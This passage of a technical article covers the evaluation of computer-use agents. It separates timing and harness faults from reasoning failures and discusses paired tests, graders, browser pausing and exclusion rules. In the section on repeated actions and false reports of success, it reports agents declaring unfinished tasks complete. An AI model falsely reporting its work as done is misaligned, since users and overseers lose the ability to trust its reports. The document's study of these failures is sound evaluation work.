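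The study counted only faults in the software between model and screen, so neither the 3% nor the 26% for observation is a share of all agent failures. The researchers confirmed 99 faults from about 2,000 user reports, then searched the other agents for the same mistakes, so the totals show how widespread a coding mistake is, not how often it makes a run fail. They also left out failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment, which may have excluded intermittent timing faults.

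The two research groups also assign different causes to the same behaviour. When an agent keeps repeating a useless action, Shao and colleagues blame the software for lacking a check to stop it, and this type of fault accounts for about 80 of their 335 failures. Zhang and colleagues would usually classify the repetition as a reasoning error. Both explanations can be correct, since either a better check or a better decision could have ended the repetition.

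### Timing faults that a log can hide

Before discussing a case, the two researchers who labelled the OSWorld failures chose the same broad category 94.6% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance given the mix of categories. They chose the same step in 85.8% of cases. However, both could see a cause proposed by an AI model, which may have steered them towards the same answer. They also worked from the same evidence, so if it left out a timing fault, both could miss it.

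The evidence was mainly screenshots from before and after each action, and the agent's reasoning. This is enough to identify some mistakes with confidence. In the chart example, the agent's statement contradicted the image it had received, so page timing made no difference.

A screenshot taken too early is harder to recognise as the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent clicks "Save", the harness takes a screenshot before the page responds, and the agent clicks again. The next screenshot shows a confirmation, which the first click may have caused, but in the log only the second click seems to have worked. If the extra click does harm, a reader may blame the agent for misreading the result. A screen recording could show what happened, but only if the reader compares it closely with the times of the clicks.

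Reasoning remains the largest cause of failure in the OSWorld sample even under generous assumptions about mislabelling. Two of the reasoning labels, redundant strategies (21 failures) and misread results (7), could easily include failures caused by a screenshot taken too early. If timing caused all 28, 82 reasoning failures would remain, or 40% of the total. The sample also has 21 clicks on the wrong target, which could have happened because the page moved. Counting those as timing failures too would bring timing to 49, still well below 82. These assumptions are extreme, since the area around the target rarely changed in Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs.

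Automatic labelling is much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues asked three AI models to diagnose the same failures, either in one pass or with a tool for inspecting individual steps. The models chose the same broad category as the researchers in 43% to 61% of cases. Labelling every failure "reasoning" would have matched the researchers in 50% to 63% of cases, depending on which agent had failed. Only 5 of the 18 combinations of agent, labelling model and method did better than always answering "reasoning".

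Newer models may label failures better, but this result is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on AI judges, including Tang and colleagues' study, which used one to classify failed live runs. The categories can also be unstable. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read failures in four different orders and invented its own subtypes each time, no subtype name appeared in more than one list, although some of the ideas overlapped.

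Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their diagnoses helped the agent. They restarted each of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 144 failed runs one step before the mistake they had identified. Claude completed 46 tasks when given an explanation of the mistake and how to correct it, compared with 20 when given only a history of its earlier steps. The explanation may not account for the whole difference, because Claude also received written descriptions of the screen after each action in those runs. Claude still failed about two-thirds of the tasks with this help, so many of them probably contained more than one obstacle.

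### Repeated actions and false reports of success

In failed runs, agents commonly repeat an action that isn't working or declare an unfinished task complete. Both look like weak judgement, but an unresponsive page or a faulty harness can also cause them.

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied these patterns in small open models on 361 OSWorld tasks. Two versions of Qwen3-VL exactly repeated their previous action in about 30% of steps, while OpenCUA-7B did so in 7%. Some repetition is legitimate, such as scrolling through a long document. But the models worked on the same tasks, so differences between pages are unlikely to explain the fourfold gap.

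Telling the larger Qwen model that it was stuck did little good. It still repeated the exact same action 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of its attempts to recover failed. Yet the model could often suggest other actions. When Lee and Choi sampled four possible actions from the same screen, all four were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%, though most alternatives were the same kind of action, such as a click in another place. Lee and Choi built a control layer that removed repeated actions from the options and checked claims that a task was finished. It raised the model's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%.

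Stronger models can behave the same way. *WebFovea* describes ten tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 kept repeating itself. The developer added a note after each ineffective action saying that nothing had detectably changed. The model acknowledged the notes in its reasoning but carried on and solved none of the ten tasks.

Feedback can help an agent that learns to use it. Yang and colleagues built a harness that reports the effect of each action in words, for example that a scroll didn't move the page or that a field contains something other than what the agent typed. When they trained the agent without these reports, its success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell from 65.0% to 57.0%. A screenshot often doesn't show whether a click selected a text field, so an agent without this information may have good reason to click again. Removing the agent's record of its earlier reasoning lowered its success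 rate more, to 41.3%.

The number of times an agent repeats an action offers a clue to the cause. A slow page can explain a second or third click, but rarely a tenth. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs, 99% of screens settled within 15.8 seconds, or about four steps for an agent that takes four seconds per step. More repetitions than that suggest either that the model isn't changing course or that something permanent is blocking the action. *WebFovea* describes a run in which the agent clicked the same dropdown nine times because the browser drew the list of options outside the page, where the screenshots didn't show it.

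False reports of success were even more common than loops for OpenCUA-7B. With a limit of 100 steps, it wrongly declared about 241 of the 361 tasks complete, roughly nine in ten of its failures. Lee and Choi then allowed it to stop only if four extra samples from the model all agreed that it had finished. False reports fell to about 172, but the agent completed only about 16 more tasks, and runs that reached the step limit rose from 19 to 65. Stopping too soon was often not the only problem, because the agent still couldn't finish most of the tasks when it had to continue.

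The harness can also give the model a false report. Shao and colleagues found a function in Skyvern, a browser agent, that marks an action as completed without rechecking the page. Some models might still check the page after receiving this message. Of the 335 failures in the study, 119 produced wrong behaviour without any error that stopped the run.

### What repeated runs can show

Running the same task several times shows whether a failure is consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only 36% in all ten runs, so it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42%.

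The researchers measure reliability as the chance that several runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k runs all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has an 80% chance of success in a single run, but only a 47% chance of succeeding three times out of three (56/120).

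An occasional success proves that the agent can solve the task, but not why the other runs failed. A page may have loaded more slowly, or the model may have chosen a different plan, since language models usually pick each word partly at random.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three small open models, but some tasks still had different outcomes across the three runs, which is why the last two columns of the table differ. Something else must therefore have varied between runs.

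| Model | Word choice | Average success | All three runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | random | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | fixed | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | random | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| OpenCUA | fixed | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | random | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | fixed | 29.0% | 20.5% |

Even with fixed word choice, the columns differ by 8 to 13 points, so something other than the model's random choices must have varied between runs. Screenshot timing is one possibility, but even a harmless visual difference can lead a model to a different action. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of three runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Variation between runs alone is therefore not evidence of a timing fault.

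Unclear instructions also contributed to failures. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state more exactly what the benchmark's grading program would accept, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Someone reading the original logs might have classed some of these failures as reasoning errors, even though the agent had interpreted the task sensibly.

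Consistent failure is just as ambiguous. An agent may fail every time because the task is beyond the model, but a blocked website, an outdated reference answer or miscalculated coordinates would produce the same record. Timing can also cause consistent failure if the harness always waits too briefly for the same slow server.

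## How to separate the two causes in an evaluation

An evaluation can separate the two causes by combining paused and live runs with a scripted solution, which shows whether a task is possible.

### The procedure

1. Write a script that carries out a correct solution to each task. Run it in the same browser, on the same network and with the same grading program as the agent.
2. Run the agent with the page paused during every model call. After each action, let the page finish responding before pausing it and taking the next screenshot.
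3. Run the agent live, with the same model, prompt, step limit and waiting rule.
4. Repeat both kinds of run, alternating between them so that a busy server affects both equally. Reset the website each time.
5. Compare the results task by task.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend using such a script, which they call an oracle solver, to show that a task is set up correctly. A run that does nothing is also worth including, because it can reveal whether the grader passes work it should fail. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. Some of the requests were impossible, and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

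A script clicks within milliseconds, so it can complete tasks that are impossible at the agent's speed. Running it again with a delay before each click, such as the 6.5 seconds that Xu measured, shows which tasks an agent would fail even if it always chose the right next step.

### Tasks that no agent could complete

The 2025 repair of OSWorld uncovered many faults that a scripted solution can expose. It took a team of roughly ten about two months, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The developers had already spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release.

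Some of the faults were timing errors in the benchmark itself. In one task, the agent had to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The set-up program moved the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If the word processor had not finished opening, the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place and could not detect the error. The office software could take a minute to open for the first time on the cloud machines. XLANG Lab made the set-up program wait until the file was open and adjusted the pauses for different types of machine.

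Other tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, blocked automated visitors or no longer offered the dates in the instructions. The developers replaced some sites, extended booking periods from four months to at least eight, and marked tasks that were likely to break again. Epoch AI warns that these continuing changes make comparisons over time uncertain, so a published score should be reported with the benchmark's version and the date of the run.

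More recently, Lù and Reddy (2026) tested agents on WorkArena, a set of benchmarks built on ServiceNow's business software. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, they report that every model failed four tasks in WorkArena's second level because items were missing from the product catalogue. On WebArena, browser crashes and network faults affected only one or two of 381 tasks per model. That figure probably understates their frequency, because the researchers retried failed tasks up to ten times.

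A task may be solvable even if every model fails it. All the models that Lù and Reddy tested scored zero on the 57 dashboard tasks in the same level of WorkArena, but the missing items explain at most four of those failures. A scripted solution would show whether the other tasks can be done.

### Graders that reject correct work

A faulty grading program can mark a successful run as a failure. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5 runs graded as failures on 165 WebArena tasks. Across four versions of the agent, the grader had rejected between 9 and 14 successful runs per version, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Typically, the answer was in an unexpected format or the grader missed a change the agent had completed.

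These errors affected the comparison between versions as well as the scores. According to the grader, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps reduced one version's successes from 49 to 43. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57, so the apparent drop almost disappeared. Grading errors could distort a comparison of paused and live runs in the same way. Reviewers should therefore check both sets by the same rules, preferably without knowing which runs were paused.

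Graders also accept wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in WebArena's text matching inflated its performance estimates by 5.2%. The two findings are compatible because Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

*WebArena Verified* audited every task in the WebArena benchmark, clarified ambiguous instructions, replaced simple text matching, and checked the website's stored data after tasks that should change it. These changes reduced false failures by about 11% for the agent tested. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* adds that researchers can grade a run later from its recorded network traffic, without a working copy of the website. The recording can also help diagnose failures, for example by showing whether a repeated click sent an order twice.

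### How to pause a browser

Playwright can pause a page's clock by replacing the functions that scripts use to read the time and schedule work, such as `Date`, `setTimeout` and `requestAnimationFrame`. The harness installs this clock before the page loads, pauses it during the model call and restarts it afterwards. During the call, a carousel whose script changes the slide every four seconds stays on the same slide. Videos and CSS animations continue because they don't depend on these functions.

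Chrome's virtual time, an experimental feature, works at a lower level. It controls the clock the browser uses to schedule a page's tasks. A harness can stop that clock or advance it by a set number of milliseconds. It can also pause the clock while a network request is outstanding, so a slow server doesn't use up the page's time.

Neither method stops anything outside the browser, so prices can still change, login sessions can expire and other customers can buy the last ticket. Pausing can also cause a failure, because it stops a countdown on the page but not the server's clock. The page may still show 20 seconds after the server has released the seats.

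Researchers who host the website themselves can also pause the server or give it a simulated clock. They can't do this on a public website, so some timing failures will still occur in the paused runs and look like capability limits. Researchers therefore need to check whether the pause works. If two screenshots taken ten seconds apart during a pause differ, or the data on the server has changed, something relevant may still be running.

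Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's environment so that other researchers can reproduce the results. A timing test needs pages that change, but it can fix the schedule of changes so that the same banner appears after the same number of seconds in every live run. Chen and Wang ran their trials with random seeds (numbers that set each trial's details) that they had not used during development.

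If a message disappears before the pause, a recording of the screen between actions can show whether the model received the information it needed.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks and the script completes 95 of them. The agent solves 72 tasks with the page paused and 60 with it live, and the script completes every task the agent solves.

| | Solved live | Failed live | Total |
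|---|---|---|---|
| Solved paused | 57 | 15 | 72 |
| Failed paused | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 40 live failures, five come from the environment, because even the script failed. Another 23 remain when the page waits for the agent (95 − 72), and timing accounts for a net 12 (72 − 60).

The 12 is the difference between the 15 tasks the agent solved only when the page was paused and the 3 it solved only when the page was live. Luck in the live run may explain the 3 and some of the 15. Some of the 23 failures may also come from faults in grading or in the harness, so 23 is an upper estimate of the failures caused by capability limits on these tasks. Reading the logs of those 23 runs is a better use of a reviewer's time than reading all 40.

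The exact McNemar test shows whether the difference could be chance. It ignores the 82 tasks with the same result in both runs and looks only at the other 18. If timing made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(18, 0) + C(18, 1) + C(18, 2) + C(18, 3)] / 2¹⁸ = 1,976 / 262,144 ≈ 0.008.

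The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the net loss runs from 4 to 20 tasks.

Comparing only the totals, as if the two runs had used different tasks, would give a p-value of about 0.07. The p-value also depends on how many tasks had different outcomes in the two runs. If the agent had solved 27 tasks only in the paused run and 15 only in the live run, the net loss would still be 12, but p would be about 0.09.

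Gan and colleagues used an exact paired test to see whether written guidance helped their agent on 165 tasks. The agent solved 20 tasks only with the guidance and 14 only without it. The net gain of six tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.392).

Repeated runs make the estimate more precise, but three runs of 100 tasks are not 300 independent tests. The analysis should calculate each task's success rate in both conditions, then compare those rates across tasks. Single runs are still common on leaderboards. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results lists only one run for Claude Fable 5, so the listed standard deviation of 0.0 is not evidence of perfect consistency.

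### Why one model is not enough

The number of tasks an agent fails because of timing can depend on its model. Suppose the agent above uses the stronger of two models, and the weaker one solves 50 tasks in paused runs and 47 in live runs. These numbers are also invented.

| | Paused | Live | Loss from timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| Stronger model | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| Gain from the stronger model | 22 | 13 | |

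The weaker model loses little to timing because it fails many of the tasks anyway. Moving from the weaker model on live pages to the stronger one on paused pages adds 25 tasks, but how that gain divides between the model and pausing depends on which the developer changes first. Changing the model first attributes 13 tasks to the model and 12 to pausing, while pausing the pages first attributes 22 to the model and 3 to pausing. Publishing all four scores avoids having to pick an order arbitrarily.

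Detecting such an interaction takes more data than detecting the timing loss. With one run of 100 tasks in each condition, the nine-point difference between the two losses would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

The stronger model may also lose more because it generates text more slowly, a difference that Tang and colleagues' token clock would remove.

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of page format depended strongly on the model, in a test that did not involve timing. Agents attempted 330 basic WorkArena tasks using either the short accessibility tree or the page's much longer HTML code. With HTML, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8% to 73.3%, while the smaller open model gpt-oss-20b dropped from 46.4% to 27.6%. The average change across the two models is close to zero, so reporting only the average would make the format seem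 unimportant.

### Changing the interface but not the timing

Comparing paused and live runs can't reveal interface problems that affect both equally. To find those, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change something else about the page or screen.

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) ran 226 tasks at three screen resolutions. The table shows success on the 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date or filling in a form.

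| Agent | 1024 × 768 | 1920 × 1080 | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% |

Claude could do most of these tasks on a small screen, so poor planning is unlikely to explain why it failed most of them at 4K. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the decline to agents misjudging where elements are on larger screens. A harness that mishandles shrunken screenshots, like the one in *WebFovea*, could produce a similar pattern.

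UI-CUBE also has 15 to 20 versions of each common type of control. For example, its 20 date pickers include pop-up calendars, typed dates and date ranges. Comparing an agent's results across versions helps developers find the controls it handles badly. But each version is a separate task, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between resolutions.

The researchers work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and their own agent came first, so the ranking should be treated with caution. Their affiliation matters less for the decline in performance between resolutions, which also affected UiPath's agent. The models date from 2025, so current ones may handle large screens better.

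### What to log and publish

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Time of each capture, decision and receipt | whether the delay came from the model or from delivering the action |
| Time of each relevant page change | whether the change came before or after the decision |
| Duration, purpose and output length of each model call | which part of the agent is slow |
| Waiting rule, step limit and time limit | whether two agents had the same chance to see a finished page |
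| Model, reasoning setting, harness, benchmark version and screen size | whether another team can repeat the run |
| Every run started, with the reason for any exclusion | whether the score leaves out inconvenient failures |

All timestamps should come from one clock or from synchronised clocks. In paused runs, they have to come from outside the page. Playwright's artificial clock controls the time that page scripts read, so the page's own clock would stand still during the model call.

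Average delay is a poor guide to how often an agent will miss a deadline. Suppose one agent always takes six seconds per action, while another takes four seconds on nine actions out of ten and 24 seconds on the tenth. Both average six seconds. With a ten-second deadline, the first agent is always on time and the second is late on one action in ten. With a five-second deadline, the first is always late and the second is on time for nine actions out of ten. A report should therefore give the full distribution, or at least the median and the 95th percentile.

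Recording the purpose of each model call shows where time could be saved. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) traces most of the delay in two leading computer-use agents to calls for planning, reflecting on progress and judging results. According to *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey that cites the study, reflection accounted for 76% to 96% of task time. Reducing reflection might save more time than speeding up screenshots, but it could also lead to worse decisions.

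*OSWorld-Human* also provides efficient human solutions for every OSWorld task, which could serve as a basis for scripted solutions. Agents took more steps than these human solutions, but later papers report different ratios. The survey gives 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps, and Cristescu and colleagues give 1.4 to 2.7 times as many. Each extra step creates another gap in which the page can change.

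Evaluations should also report total task time. In *OSExpert* (2026), a test of more complex desktop work, agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts. The study attributes part of the extra time to agents replanning after every screen change.

Researchers can check the procedure by adding a known delay, for example with Kara and colleagues' proxy. If the paused runs wait for the page to finish loading, the extra failures should appear mainly in the live runs.

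### Which runs to leave out

Leaving out a task that nobody could complete is reasonable. In the worked example, removing the five tasks that the script failed raises the live score from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 95, or 63.2%.

Choosing exclusions after seeing the results causes problems. Suppose a page loaded slowly in 20 of the 95 remaining tasks, and the agent solved ten of these and failed ten. A reviewer who reads only the failures might call those ten "environment errors" and remove them.

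| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count all 95 tasks | 60/95 = 63.2% |
| Remove all 20 tasks with a slow page | 50/75 = 66.7% |
| Remove only the ten failures with a slow page | 60/85 = 70.6% |

The last rule raises the score by more than seven points without any improvement in the agent, because it keeps the agent's successes on slow pages but discards its failures. Removing all 20 treats successes and failures alike, but the score then covers only pages that loaded quickly. In an evaluation of timing, that would remove much of what it is meant to measure.

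Such exclusions can also favour slower agents. If a login expires after ten minutes, an agent that takes 15 minutes will hit the limit and one that takes five won't. Removing expired sessions as technical faults would improve only the slower agent's score.

An error message alone doesn't identify the cause of a failure. A timeout may mean that the server was down, but Playwright also reports one if the agent tries to click a button that never becomes available. Lù and Reddy found that some pages exceeded a small model's input limit, which caused errors in up to 11 tasks. The log listed these as API errors, but larger models handled the same pages.

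Researchers should therefore write the exclusion rule before the runs, base it on evidence that doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeded, and apply it to every agent. They can get that evidence by running the script just before and after each live run. If the script fails both times, the website was probably not working. Automatic retries need a rule as well, because repeating a run after every timeout can remove the timing failures from the results.

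*Web$hell* (2026) covered 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks in its evaluation, leaving out 23 that needed a copy of Wikipedia the researchers could not download. This exclusion is clear because readers can see how many tasks are missing, and the reason is unrelated to the agent's performance on them.

Lù and Reddy were stricter and counted every remaining error as a failure, including the four tasks with missing catalogue items. This slightly understates what the models can do, but it gives no agent credit for a task it didn't complete. Publishing the score with and without exclusions would show how much the rule changes it.
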